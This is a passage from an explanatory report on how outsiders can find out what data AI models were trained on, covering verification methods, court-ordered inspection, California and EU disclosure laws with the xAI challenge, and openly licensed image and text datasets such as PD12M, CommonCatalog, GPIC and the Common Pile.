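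Rerunning a random sample of a training run's segments is cheaper than rerunning them all, but it can miss a small deception. If the builder lied about 10 of 1,000 segments, a verifier who reruns 50 at random has about a 40% chance of catching at least one lie, at 5% of the cost of training. The verifier must also tolerate small rounding differences between runs, and a dishonest builder may be able to hide something within that tolerance.

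Secure hardware could make the rerun unnecessary. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement of which program ran, with hashes of its input and output. If one statement contains the hashes of the dataset and the final weights, a verifier can tell that training on that dataset produced those weights, without seeing either. This adds fairly little computing time, but the builder has to set it up before training and use it on every machine, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program.

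A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check how a model was trained without trusting a manufacturer. The builder computes a proof that the committed weights result from correct training on the committed data, and the proof reveals nothing else about either. Computing it is slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), reports about 15 minutes of computation for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters and 16 pictures per step. OpenAI's training of CLIP took about 390,000 steps. Even at 15 minutes per step, the proof would take about 11 years, and CLIP's steps involve a much larger model and 2,000 times as many pictures.

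All of these methods verify claims about particular files, so searching the list by hash still misses resized copies. The proof would also still be correct if a builder started from another company's weights or trained on captions written by a model that had processed the picture.

### Inspection under a court order

Courts can force a company to open its files. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Training data is too large and too sensitive to hand over, so the parties usually agree on how experts may inspect it. In the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 that the authors' representatives would examine the data at OpenAI's office, on a secured computer without internet access. The representatives had to sign confidentiality agreements and couldn't bring recording devices.

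Legal discovery can produce much firmer evidence than tests on a model. In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge Alsup could report that the company's pirated books included at least five million copies from Library Genesis, at least two million from another pirate library, and the Books3 collection. No membership test could have established this from the model's behaviour, because the evidence was in download records. Discovery also covers internal messages, which can show what employees knew about their sources.

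Searching training data is laborious even for those with access to it. Lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines the company had set up for them. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results on one of the machines, after experts and lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to tell where the newspapers' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

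Sometimes the training data has been deleted, and experts have to rely on internal messages, program code and download logs instead. In 2022, before authors sued it, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books that came from Library Genesis. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over internal messages about why it had deleted them. American courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the company that deleted it, but only if the company had a duty to keep it and meant to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit usually has no such consequence.

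Inspection is also expensive, and it mainly helps the people who sue, because confidentiality rules keep most of the results from the public. A case that settles may end before the experts report. European courts generally order much less disclosure, which makes it harder to obtain the kind of evidence missing from Like Company v Google, where Szpunar saw nothing to support the assumption that Gemini had been trained on the publisher's articles.

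Published summaries of training data may help people decide whom to ask, but they are too general to show whether a particular picture was used. The table compares methods that can give more specific answers.

| Route | Access needed | Question answered | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The full corpus | Membership and composition | Strong for the corpus; for the model, only if the builder trained on the same files |
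| Output tracing | The full corpus and the model's output | Whether the same words were in the data | Strong for the match, weak for cause |
| Membership inference | The model, ideally with a close reference model | Membership of one item | Weak, unless the model saw the item many times |
| Dataset inference | The model and matching items from outside the data | Membership of a collection | Strong with a good comparison set, misleading with a bad one |
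| Canaries | The model, and codes published beforehand | Membership of marked material | Strong, because the error rate is known |
| Hash commitment | The published hash and a short proof | Whether a file was on the builder's list | Strong for the list; doesn't show what the model learned from |
| Training transcript | Data, checkpoints and computing power | Whether the stated data produced the model | Fairly strong; depends on how much the verifier reruns |
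| Secure hardware | Signed statements from the chips | Whether the stated data produced the model | Strong if the manufacturer and program are trustworthy |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the commitments | Whether the stated data produced the model | Very strong, but too costly for large models |
| Court-ordered inspection | The company's files and messages | Membership, composition and origin | Strong for whatever the company has kept |

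## Disclosure laws and who answers for training data

Even if an auditor proves that a company trained on a stolen photograph, nobody has to act on the finding unless someone is accountable. Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain its conduct and the other can question the explanation, judge it and impose a consequence. Saying that a company "is accountable for its training data" therefore means little until we know who can demand the explanation, what it must cover, and what happens if it is inadequate or never given.

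Transparency only means that outsiders can get the information. An organisation can be transparent without being accountable, and the reverse is also possible. LAION published its whole index, but a patient who found their medical photographs in it was only told that the website hosting them was responsible. OpenAI keeps its data secret, but it was accountable to a judge, who could penalise it for refusing to open its files to the newspapers' lawyers. It had to open them, though the public learned little as a result.

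California and the European Union now require companies to publish summaries of their training data, partly in the hope that transparency will lead to accountability. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare such rules to nutrition labels on food. They consider data transparency crucial for accountability but find that current policies often fall short of their aims, partly because lawmakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

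### How each party can blame another

Suppose the lighthouse photographer finds a near-copy of the picture on a greeting card. The card company, the deployer, used somebody else's image generator and does not know what data it was trained on. The model builder took its image-text pairs from a public index. The curator of the index distributed only a link that anyone could open, not the picture itself. The web archive stored the text of a page whose owner could have blocked its crawler. Each of them can truthfully refer the photographer to someone else.

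It is fairer to ask each party about the decisions it made. LAION could have deleted the patient's photographs from its index. The card company couldn't inspect the training data, but it could choose a different generator or check its designs before printing them. The builder has the most to answer for, because it decided to train on the pictures and only it could have kept a record of which ones it used.

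Both disclosure laws put the main duty on the builder. An archive or curator that doesn't build models doesn't have to publish a summary. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as a builder in some cases, but under the EU rules it has to describe only the data it added and name the original model. For the rest of the training data, the photographer has to rely on the original builder's summary.

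### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before making a system or a substantial modification available to Californians. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and national security systems available only to a federal entity.

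The law lists twelve topics. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses them for all the company's systems in a single statement of fewer than 300 words.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand language and the world |
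| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark and patent | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain |
| Whether purchased or licensed | Mentions partnerships, but not purchases or licences |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
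| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance, and steps to reduce personal information |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use in development | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Used |

OpenAI addresses nearly every topic, but a photographer could have guessed most of what it discloses. Even the dates are hard to interpret. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 on web text in 2020, so the 2021 date probably refers only to systems that the law covers.

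Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's numbered topics, which makes its format clearer than OpenAI's and easier to check against the law. Like OpenAI's, it doesn't name the datasets' owners. Under sources and owners, it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", and explains that the proprietary ones include commissioned and synthetic data. Under purpose, it describes the company's mission to combine emotional and raw intelligence.

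Anthropic also kept its first disclosure general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) says many smaller developers seem to have been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and will probably base their own summaries on it. Vague disclosures could therefore become the norm.

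Part of the vagueness comes from the law. According to Ervin Cohen & Jessup, another law firm, legislators replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" because a developer's choice of datasets might be valuable information. The firm still doubts that one collective summary is enough. If a developer lists some sources without linking them to specific datasets, readers can't tell who owned or supplied each dataset.

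AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an analysis for the state Assembly named California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. In practice, developers answer mainly to the state, and AB 2013 gives an illustrator who finds a summary useless no right to a better one.

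### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that datasets are valuable because competitors don't know about them, so forcing a company to reveal them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and is too vague to follow.

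On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning on speech. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information for choosing between products. American courts let states regulate commercial speech more freely than political speech, but such regulation must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary.

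xAI had argued that its trade secrets would be of no value to consumers. Bernal thought this "strains credulity", since someone might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data. He also rejected the vagueness argument for now, because a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary" and xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset" in its own complaint.

The ruling left open whether the law violates xAI's speech rights. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, but not the likelihood it needed for an early order. More evidence could show that the summaries do little for consumers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", which suggests that a more specific case might have done better.

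xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants the judges to apply the strictest test for compelled speech, and argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts and that xAI hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the state, which argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

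CAIDP, a policy group that follows the case, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI claims secrecy for material it obtained from other people. This misses part of xAI's point, because a company's choice of sources can be a secret even if it owns none of them. A rival could learn a lot from OpenAI's list of search queries for CLIP. xAI's disclosure under the law it is challenging would help a rival very little, since it says roughly that xAI used public internet data and third-party material.

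Vague summaries therefore make it hard for xAI to show that disclosure harms it and for California to show that disclosure helps anyone. If the state demands more detail to make the summaries useful, xAI's trade-secret argument gets stronger. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a limit that the law's open-ended list doesn't set.

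The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still have to publish their summaries. Even if xAI wins this appeal, its relief will be temporary, because the court is reviewing Bernal's refusal to suspend the law, not the final outcome of the case.

### The European template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Unlike California, the EU supplies a form for this summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to every stage of training, and to models whose weights are free to download as well as commercial ones.

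How much detail a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from. It must name each large public dataset, defined as one that makes up more than 3% of its public data for a given type of content, such as text or images. For pictures it licensed from rights holders, it need only say that it has such agreements. It names other private datasets only if their use is already public or it chooses to reveal them. The Commission allows less detail for private data partly to protect trade secrets and partly because rights holders who signed a licence already know about it.

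The most useful field for outsiders is the one on websites, where a provider has to list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content came from each. A provider that crawled ten million domains would have to name a million, and an illustrator's own website might well be among them if it had many large pictures. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

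OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and much more informative than the company's California disclosure, but it lists no domain names in this field.

| Field in the template | What a provider should enter | OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of image data | One of three ranges | More than 1 billion images |
| Large public datasets | Name and link, or a description with dates | Text from Common Crawl, with no link or version |
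| Other public datasets | General description | Includes image-text datasets, without names |
| Commercial licences from rights holders | Yes or no | "Other", with a description of partnerships |
| Crawlers | Names and behaviour | GPTBot, designed to respect robots.txt |
| Period of crawling | First and last month | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Main domains | Top 10% by amount of content | Categories, such as patent repositories and community sites |
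| Opt-outs | Measures taken before training | robots.txt rules for GPTBot |

OpenAI's answer about domains, a list of website categories, doesn't seem to meet the disclosure requirement. In the form, the Commission asks for domain names, gives "example.com" as a model and suggests attaching a file. OpenAI might defend its answer by pointing to the Commission's explanation, which twice mentions a summary in "summarised narrative form". MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the requirement soon after the template came out.

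The crawling dates are also odd. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so it can't have crawled the web itself in March 2013. Some of the pages may have come from another organisation's crawl, but the summary contains no explanation. In its Californian text, OpenAI says data collection began in about 2018. Both dates could be right if one is when somebody archived a page and the other is when OpenAI acquired it.

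### Gaps in the form

A provider could complete every field and still leave out most of what a photographer needs. The three size ranges are so broad that DataComp-1B, LAION-5B and CommonPool would all fall into the top range for images, although the largest has about nine times as many pairs as the smallest. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these ranges over the precise figures for size and composition that the organisation had recommended.

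The list of domains also excludes public datasets that someone else compiled, such as Common Crawl. A provider that relies on Common Crawl for most of its text can therefore name the archive without listing the websites in it. The omission would matter less if the provider gave the dates of the crawls it used, because outsiders could then search those crawls for a particular page.

The template doesn't mention datasets that contain only links, and they fit it badly. A builder could list LAION's index as a public dataset, but the builder then downloads the pictures from thousands of websites, which looks more like scraping. Builders who treat such an index only as a public dataset can leave the domains off their lists, although anyone with the index could still count them. If a builder doesn't name the index either, as OpenAI didn't for its image-text datasets, outsiders can't count the domains.

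If a domain isn't on the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected content from it. That answer could be more useful to a photographer than the whole summary, but providers don't have to give it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market before August 2025. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, could not enforce the rule until August 2026. It can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

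The office checks only whether a provider has filled in the form properly. It won't investigate whether a company trained on a particular picture, and an adequate summary doesn't make the training lawful. A photographer who objects to the training itself still has to go to court.

In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that developers of open-source models had begun to publish summaries, but the companies behind Gemini, Claude and GPT had not. The enforcement deadline seems to have changed that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the office's powers began.

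The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has been collecting and grading the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. None named the websites the company had crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving a version. Some companies had put their summaries on pages so obscure that the researchers found them only by accident.

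Microsoft also wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it used them for that model. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, even though the form has a section on illegal content. This is one of the more serious omissions, given that such material had already been found in LAION-5B.

By 2 December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that, on a preliminary assessment, should have had one but didn't. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, but by December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The lab's grades for image generators vary widely.

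| Image generator | Company | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Bria and Adobe, the two companies with the best grades for usefulness, market their image generators as trained on licensed pictures, so they risk less by naming their sources than a company that scraped the open web. The grades measure disclosure, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company obtained data unlawfully. They also reflect one research group's idea of a good summary, although the domain names are missing regardless of how the summaries are scored.

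The European Commission told rights holders in its *General FAQ* to expect detailed information about public and private datasets and scraped data. Most summaries provide much less. According to the lab, which cites the news site Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied, and they could face fines. If the office accepts website categories in place of domain names, other companies will have little reason to provide more.

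### The case for a list of works

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would go much further than either law. The version that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 would let copyright owners sue a developer that didn't give them a list of the materials it used or notify them as the bill requires. They could claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. The bill stalled in 2025 and was back before the California Senate in June 2026.

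Supporters of disclosure laws want to give creative workers more leverage against large technology companies. A membership test can't reliably show that a model trained on a particular photograph, and inspecting a company's files usually means suing it first, so it seems fair to make the developer help establish what was in the training data. An owner who knew that their picture was included could decide whether to negotiate, sue or do nothing.

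Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues on Techdirt that nobody could comply with the bill. It concerns works registered with the US Copyright Office, which has no list that a computer could compare with a dataset. Some owners register works without depositing a copy that the public can view. Pictures online often have no information about their owner or registration, and the same page may contain both copyrighted and public domain pictures.

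Mullin also thinks the burden would fall hardest on small developers. The bill would apply to someone who adapts an existing model at home as well as to OpenAI, although later amendments exempt universities and government bodies. Large companies could hire lawyers to deal with it. Mullin adds that copyright owners can already sue, and that states shouldn't add new rules while federal courts are still deciding whether training is fair use.

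The EFF is right about a complete list. Lee and colleagues found that few scraped pictures in CommonPool come with a copyright notice. Even a notice doesn't show whether the owner registered the work.

But much of this difficulty disappears if the owner asks first. A photographer could send the developer a picture with proof of registration, and the developer could search its files for that picture without needing to know who owned anything else. The developer would still have to keep searchable records, which would be a burden for a small project, and the search could miss altered copies.

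Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, told California lawmakers not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Gray said that AI companies were working more with copyright holders and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. Few photographers have the Associated Press's bargaining power, so such contracts are a poor substitute for telling a photographer whether a particular picture was used.

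### What a dataset contains and why

Disclosure of training data remains poor by broader measures too. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about how it builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Stanford had changed some of the indicators and added companies, so greater secrecy does not explain all of the drop.

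Training data was among the weakest areas for transparency. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) notes that companies were especially opaque about how they acquire the data and about its characteristics. Orr considers current summaries of training data vague but doubts that more detail of the same kind would make companies accountable.

He argues that knowing what a dataset contains tells us little about why its makers included it. They make many choices as they go along, then write them up as an orderly procedure, so readers can't see the alternatives or how to object. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for example, don't explain how their crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English, and a list of the collected pages would show that imbalance but not the decision that caused it.

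Orr is right about LAION-5B, which is a good test because its creators published both the index and their method. The index includes every pair's CLIP score, but the creators explain only in the announcement that people chose the cut-off by eye. Knowing this makes the cut-off much easier to challenge, since someone could ask who looked, at which pictures, and whether a different cut-off would have kept more captions of a particular kind.

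But knowing why LAION chose its filters wouldn't have led the Stanford researchers to the abuse images, or the patient to the medical photographs. Nobody at LAION had decided to include either. In a dataset of billions of items, much of what causes harm is included without anyone choosing it, and victims need to find the item before they can argue about how the data was selected.

OpenAI outlined how it built CLIP's training data but kept the data secret, so outsiders can't check its explanation. A company can more easily invent a respectable reason for its choices afterwards than fake billions of files that have to match a finished model.

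Orr claims only that disclosing contents is not enough, and these cases support that. They give less reason to play down more detailed disclosure, which could help people find their own work or private information. The reasons for choosing the data matter more to someone who objects to the overall mix, such as the small share of pictures from a particular country. In both cases, somebody must have the power to demand a better answer. American courts can already do this in lawsuits, as with OpenAI's messages about the book datasets it deleted.

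### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator in France put a drawing of a lighthouse on her website in 2019, and a fan later copied it to Pinterest. She wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on it.

She learns from OpenAI's California summary that the company has collected public images since about 2018 and that some may be under copyright. She can't tell from this whether her drawing is in the data. Popular AI, which considers the same question for an illustrator and Grok, says such a summary may provide a source and a collection period to check. OpenAI's summary gives the period, but no source specific enough for her to search.

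The European summary is more helpful. She can learn from it that OpenAI used over a billion images, that it collected their captions and alt text too, and that its crawler is called GPTBot. If she has kept her website's access logs, she can search them for that name. If GPTBot visited the drawing's address, OpenAI probably has a copy, but she still wouldn't know whether the picture was kept after filtering or whether the model learned from it.

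Even if GPTBot never visited her site, OpenAI may have trained on her drawing. OpenAI also used image-text datasets that it doesn't name, and one of them may include her page or the copy on Pinterest. She can search LAION's or CommonPool's index if she has the skill and storage, but she would be guessing that OpenAI used that dataset. She can block GPTBot in her robots.txt file, which should keep it off her site in future but won't remove any copies OpenAI already has or protect the one on Pinterest.

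A proper list of domains would narrow this down. If her website were on the list, she would know that OpenAI had trained on something from it, though perhaps only the text of her biography. If the list included Pinterest, she would learn almost nothing, because Pinterest hosts pictures from millions of people.

She could write to OpenAI and ask about her website, as the Commission recommends, but OpenAI doesn't have to reply. She could also complain to the AI Office that OpenAI listed no domain names in the field for them. The office can order OpenAI to supply the list and fine the company if it refuses, but the office won't check whether her drawing was in the data.

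## Datasets built so that they can be kept and shared

The illustrator has to guess because OpenAI hasn't published the pictures it trained on. A curator who collects only works that anyone may copy can store the files, give everyone the same copy and let people search it. Nobody then has to rely on links that may break or on a company's description of its own data. Several groups have built such datasets since 2023. These datasets largely solve the problem of missing files, but their curators still have to trust other people's licence labels and have far less material to choose from.

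### Public Domain 12M

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes PD12M, a collection of 12.4 million captioned pictures. The team works for Spawning, a company that also runs a registry where people can opt out of AI training. They accepted only pictures labelled as public domain or as CC0, a Creative Commons tool that owners use to give up their rights.

The team started with about 38 million pictures. Museums, libraries and similar institutions supplied 23.1 million, Wikimedia Commons 11.3 million, and the nature-observation site iNaturalist 3.2 million. The team read through the user-added tags on Wikimedia and excluded pictures whose tags implied another licence. They also waited two weeks before downloading anything from Wikimedia or iNaturalist, so that volunteers there had time to remove bad uploads. None of the links appeared in Spawning's registry, compared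 with 25.4% of the links in CC3M, an older web-scraped dataset.

The team then set aside 8.7 million scans of written pages, removed duplicates and small files, and dropped the half that a program rated least attractive. Filters for nudity and ethnic slurs flagged fewer than 0.05% of the original 38 million, which suggests that museums and volunteers had already done much of the checking.

Spawning replaced the original descriptions with captions from Florence-2, a Microsoft model that describes pictures. Old descriptions can contain personal details, which a model might memorise. But Florence-2 might describe an old painting as being in the style of a living artist, and an image generator could then imitate that artist on request without having trained on their work. Spawning therefore deleted the names of artists who were still alive after 1954.

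Amazon's cloud service hosts the picture files, and anyone can download them without an account. This also saves museums some money, because when a dataset is a list of links, the original websites pay for the traffic each time another laboratory downloads the pictures.

### Swapping one picture for another

When a dataset stores its files, some of them still have to be deleted. Anyone can flag a picture in PD12M on Source.Plus, Spawning's search site, which hides it immediately. Spawning then either restores the picture or replaces it with a similar one from about 25 million other public-domain pictures. Spawning chooses the replacement by comparing embeddings of the pictures' content and appearance, their attractiveness scores, their dimensions and several other features. Each item has its own changelog.

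Spawning says in *it takes a village to raise a dataset* that it can replace pictures "without disrupting the dataset's statistical characteristics". That is plausible for average results. Replacing 1,000 pictures changes less than 0.01% of PD12M, and researchers who lost 7% of a CommonPool subset usually saw their scores fall by a point or less.

Replacing a removed picture with a substitute doesn't allow an exact rerun, however. Putting the substitute in the same place in the training order is better than leaving a gap, because all the other pictures stay in the same batches. But the model still learns something slightly different from that batch, and every later step builds on the difference. The new version also doesn't let anyone find out what the removed picture had taught the model.

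The substitutes may also be slightly worse, because the 25 million pictures in reserve are probably mostly ones the team had rejected. Subtracting PD12M's 12.4 million pictures from the original 38 million leaves almost exactly that number. For a rare subject, there may be no close match. When a picture is replaced because of what it shows, a close match is undesirable, since the nearest equivalent of a racist caricature is likely to be another racist caricature.

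Meyer and colleagues don't report training a model before and after a set of replacements, so the effect of replacing pictures is untested. Researchers would also need to know which version of the dataset an earlier paper used. Spawning's *PD12M* page on Hugging Face has a history of changes to the index, but an old index is only useful for a rerun if the old picture files still exist. Spawning's list of datasets there dates the last update to January 2025, so the history can't include any pictures replaced since then.

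### CommonCatalog and its models

PD12M excludes most Creative Commons photographs because their licences usually require credit. Gokaslan and colleagues included such photographs in CommonCatalog, the Flickr collection of about 67 million pictures. They started from YFCC100M, an older list of Flickr items, downloaded larger versions of the photographs, and left out those whose licences forbid adaptations.

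Only about 31% of the photographs had any accompanying text, and it was often just a title or a web address. The team therefore used BLIP-2, a captioning model, to describe all of them. They call this "telephoning", after the children's game in which a message changes as players pass it on. For example, BLIP-2 captioned a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". An image generator trained on such captions is less likely to connect the name Snoopy with the character's appearance.

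To find out whether 67 million pictures were enough, the team first trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on all 1.1 billion pictures they could still download from LAION's English data, and on random subsets of 90 million, 10 million and 1 million. Automatic quality scores got worse only at 1 million. The model may have been too small to benefit from more data, but average scores can also miss the loss of rare subjects.

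They then trained their own image generators, CommonCanvas, on CommonCatalog. Raters compared pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one by CommonCanvas and one by the public version of Stable Diffusion 2. They preferred CommonCanvas 37% of the time when it had trained only on the 26 million pictures licensed for commercial use, and 38% when it had trained on all 67 million. A version with a main network about three times as large showed no statistically significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2.

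This is a good result for a model trained on less than 3% as many pictures as LAION's English data contains. But the version that matched Stable Diffusion 2 had a larger network, and its training data included photographs that companies may not use commercially. CommonCanvas was also worse at faces, paintings and general photography. Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022, so matching it is little evidence that CommonCanvas can compete with current generators.

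### A dataset that isn't supposed to change

*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection for comparing image generators, with 100 million training pictures from Flickr and Wikimedia, plus 200,000 for checking progress during training and a million for the final test. Hugging Face hosts all 12.9 terabytes. The team holds that a benchmark dataset "cannot change over time", so every laboratory should be able to train and test on the same files.

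Other researchers adopted GPIC within months. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses its fixed training and test sets. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) reports training a new model and the models it was compared with on GPIC, and releases the weights. Differences in how many of the images each developer had downloaded therefore can't explain why one model did better than another.

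If someone finds a private photograph in a dataset that its curator has promised never to change, the curator has to choose between removing the picture and keeping the benchmark fixed. Spawning's system handles removals better, while GPIC is better for exact comparisons.

GPIC records each picture's licence, credit line and download time, but leaves out its web address to avoid publishing another huge list of links. Someone who doubts a licence has to find the original Flickr page without a direct link. LAION-5B is almost the reverse of GPIC, with the addresses but no pictures.

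### Openly licensed text

The best evidence on whether open data can replace scraped data comes from text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. It includes only text that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose, which excludes text under non-commercial licences.

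The Common Pile v0.1 also searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice. Such a notice may cover only one photograph on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

| Corpus | Size | Main characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 TB | Mostly English, 30 sources |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 TB | Many languages, incomplete licence records |
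| KL3M | 3 TB | Almost entirely government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 0.85 TB | 12 sources, including one without an open licence |
| German Commons | 154.56 billion tokens | German, 41 sources |

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on Common Corpus, KL3M and the Open License Corpus on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web scrape, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did better than the FineWeb model on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but clearly worse on several tests of common sense. The Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports, which earlier research had linked to one of the common sense tests.

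The team then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. The one trained on one trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. The one trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2, although the team had to use some sources as many as 16 times.

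Those rivals date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model from Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. The Comma results show that open text works about as well as scraped text in equal amounts, at least at this size, but not that there is enough open text to match a model trained on 18 times as much.

### When the label is wrong

All of these collections rely on somebody having labelled the works correctly. A Flickr user can upload another person's photograph and mark it CC0, and a curator who trusts the label will give away something the uploader never owned. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". Because of it, they excluded whole sources, including YouTube Commons and OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. For video transcripts, they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original material.

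Meyer and colleagues checked at least 12,400 pictures by eye, over 0.1% of PD12M. If one licence label in a thousand were wrong, the dataset would contain about 12,400 mislabelled pictures, and a random check of this size would include only about a dozen of them. The reviewers might not notice even those, because a stolen photograph looks like any other. Spawning therefore doesn't guarantee the licence of any single work, and advises organisations to verify the licences themselves.

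A correct licence from the photographer doesn't cover the rights of the people in a picture or of a company that owns a character in it. For example, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* shows that CommonCanvas, which was trained only on Creative Commons photographs, can draw a recognisable SpongeBob SquarePants.

The licence on a whole dataset can also mislead. GPIC and MONET each have about 100 million pictures and a permissive software licence, but around 62% of MONET's pictures come from LAION and COYO, which were both scraped from the web. MONET disclaims ownership of the web data. It excludes pictures from stock-photo sites such as Shutterstock, but warns that this is not "a representation of legal clearance".

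*Dynaword* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between data that people can rebuild, data they can download, and data they may also change and share. MONET belongs in the second category. GPIC belongs in the third if its licence labels are right.

### Captions from models trained on scraped data

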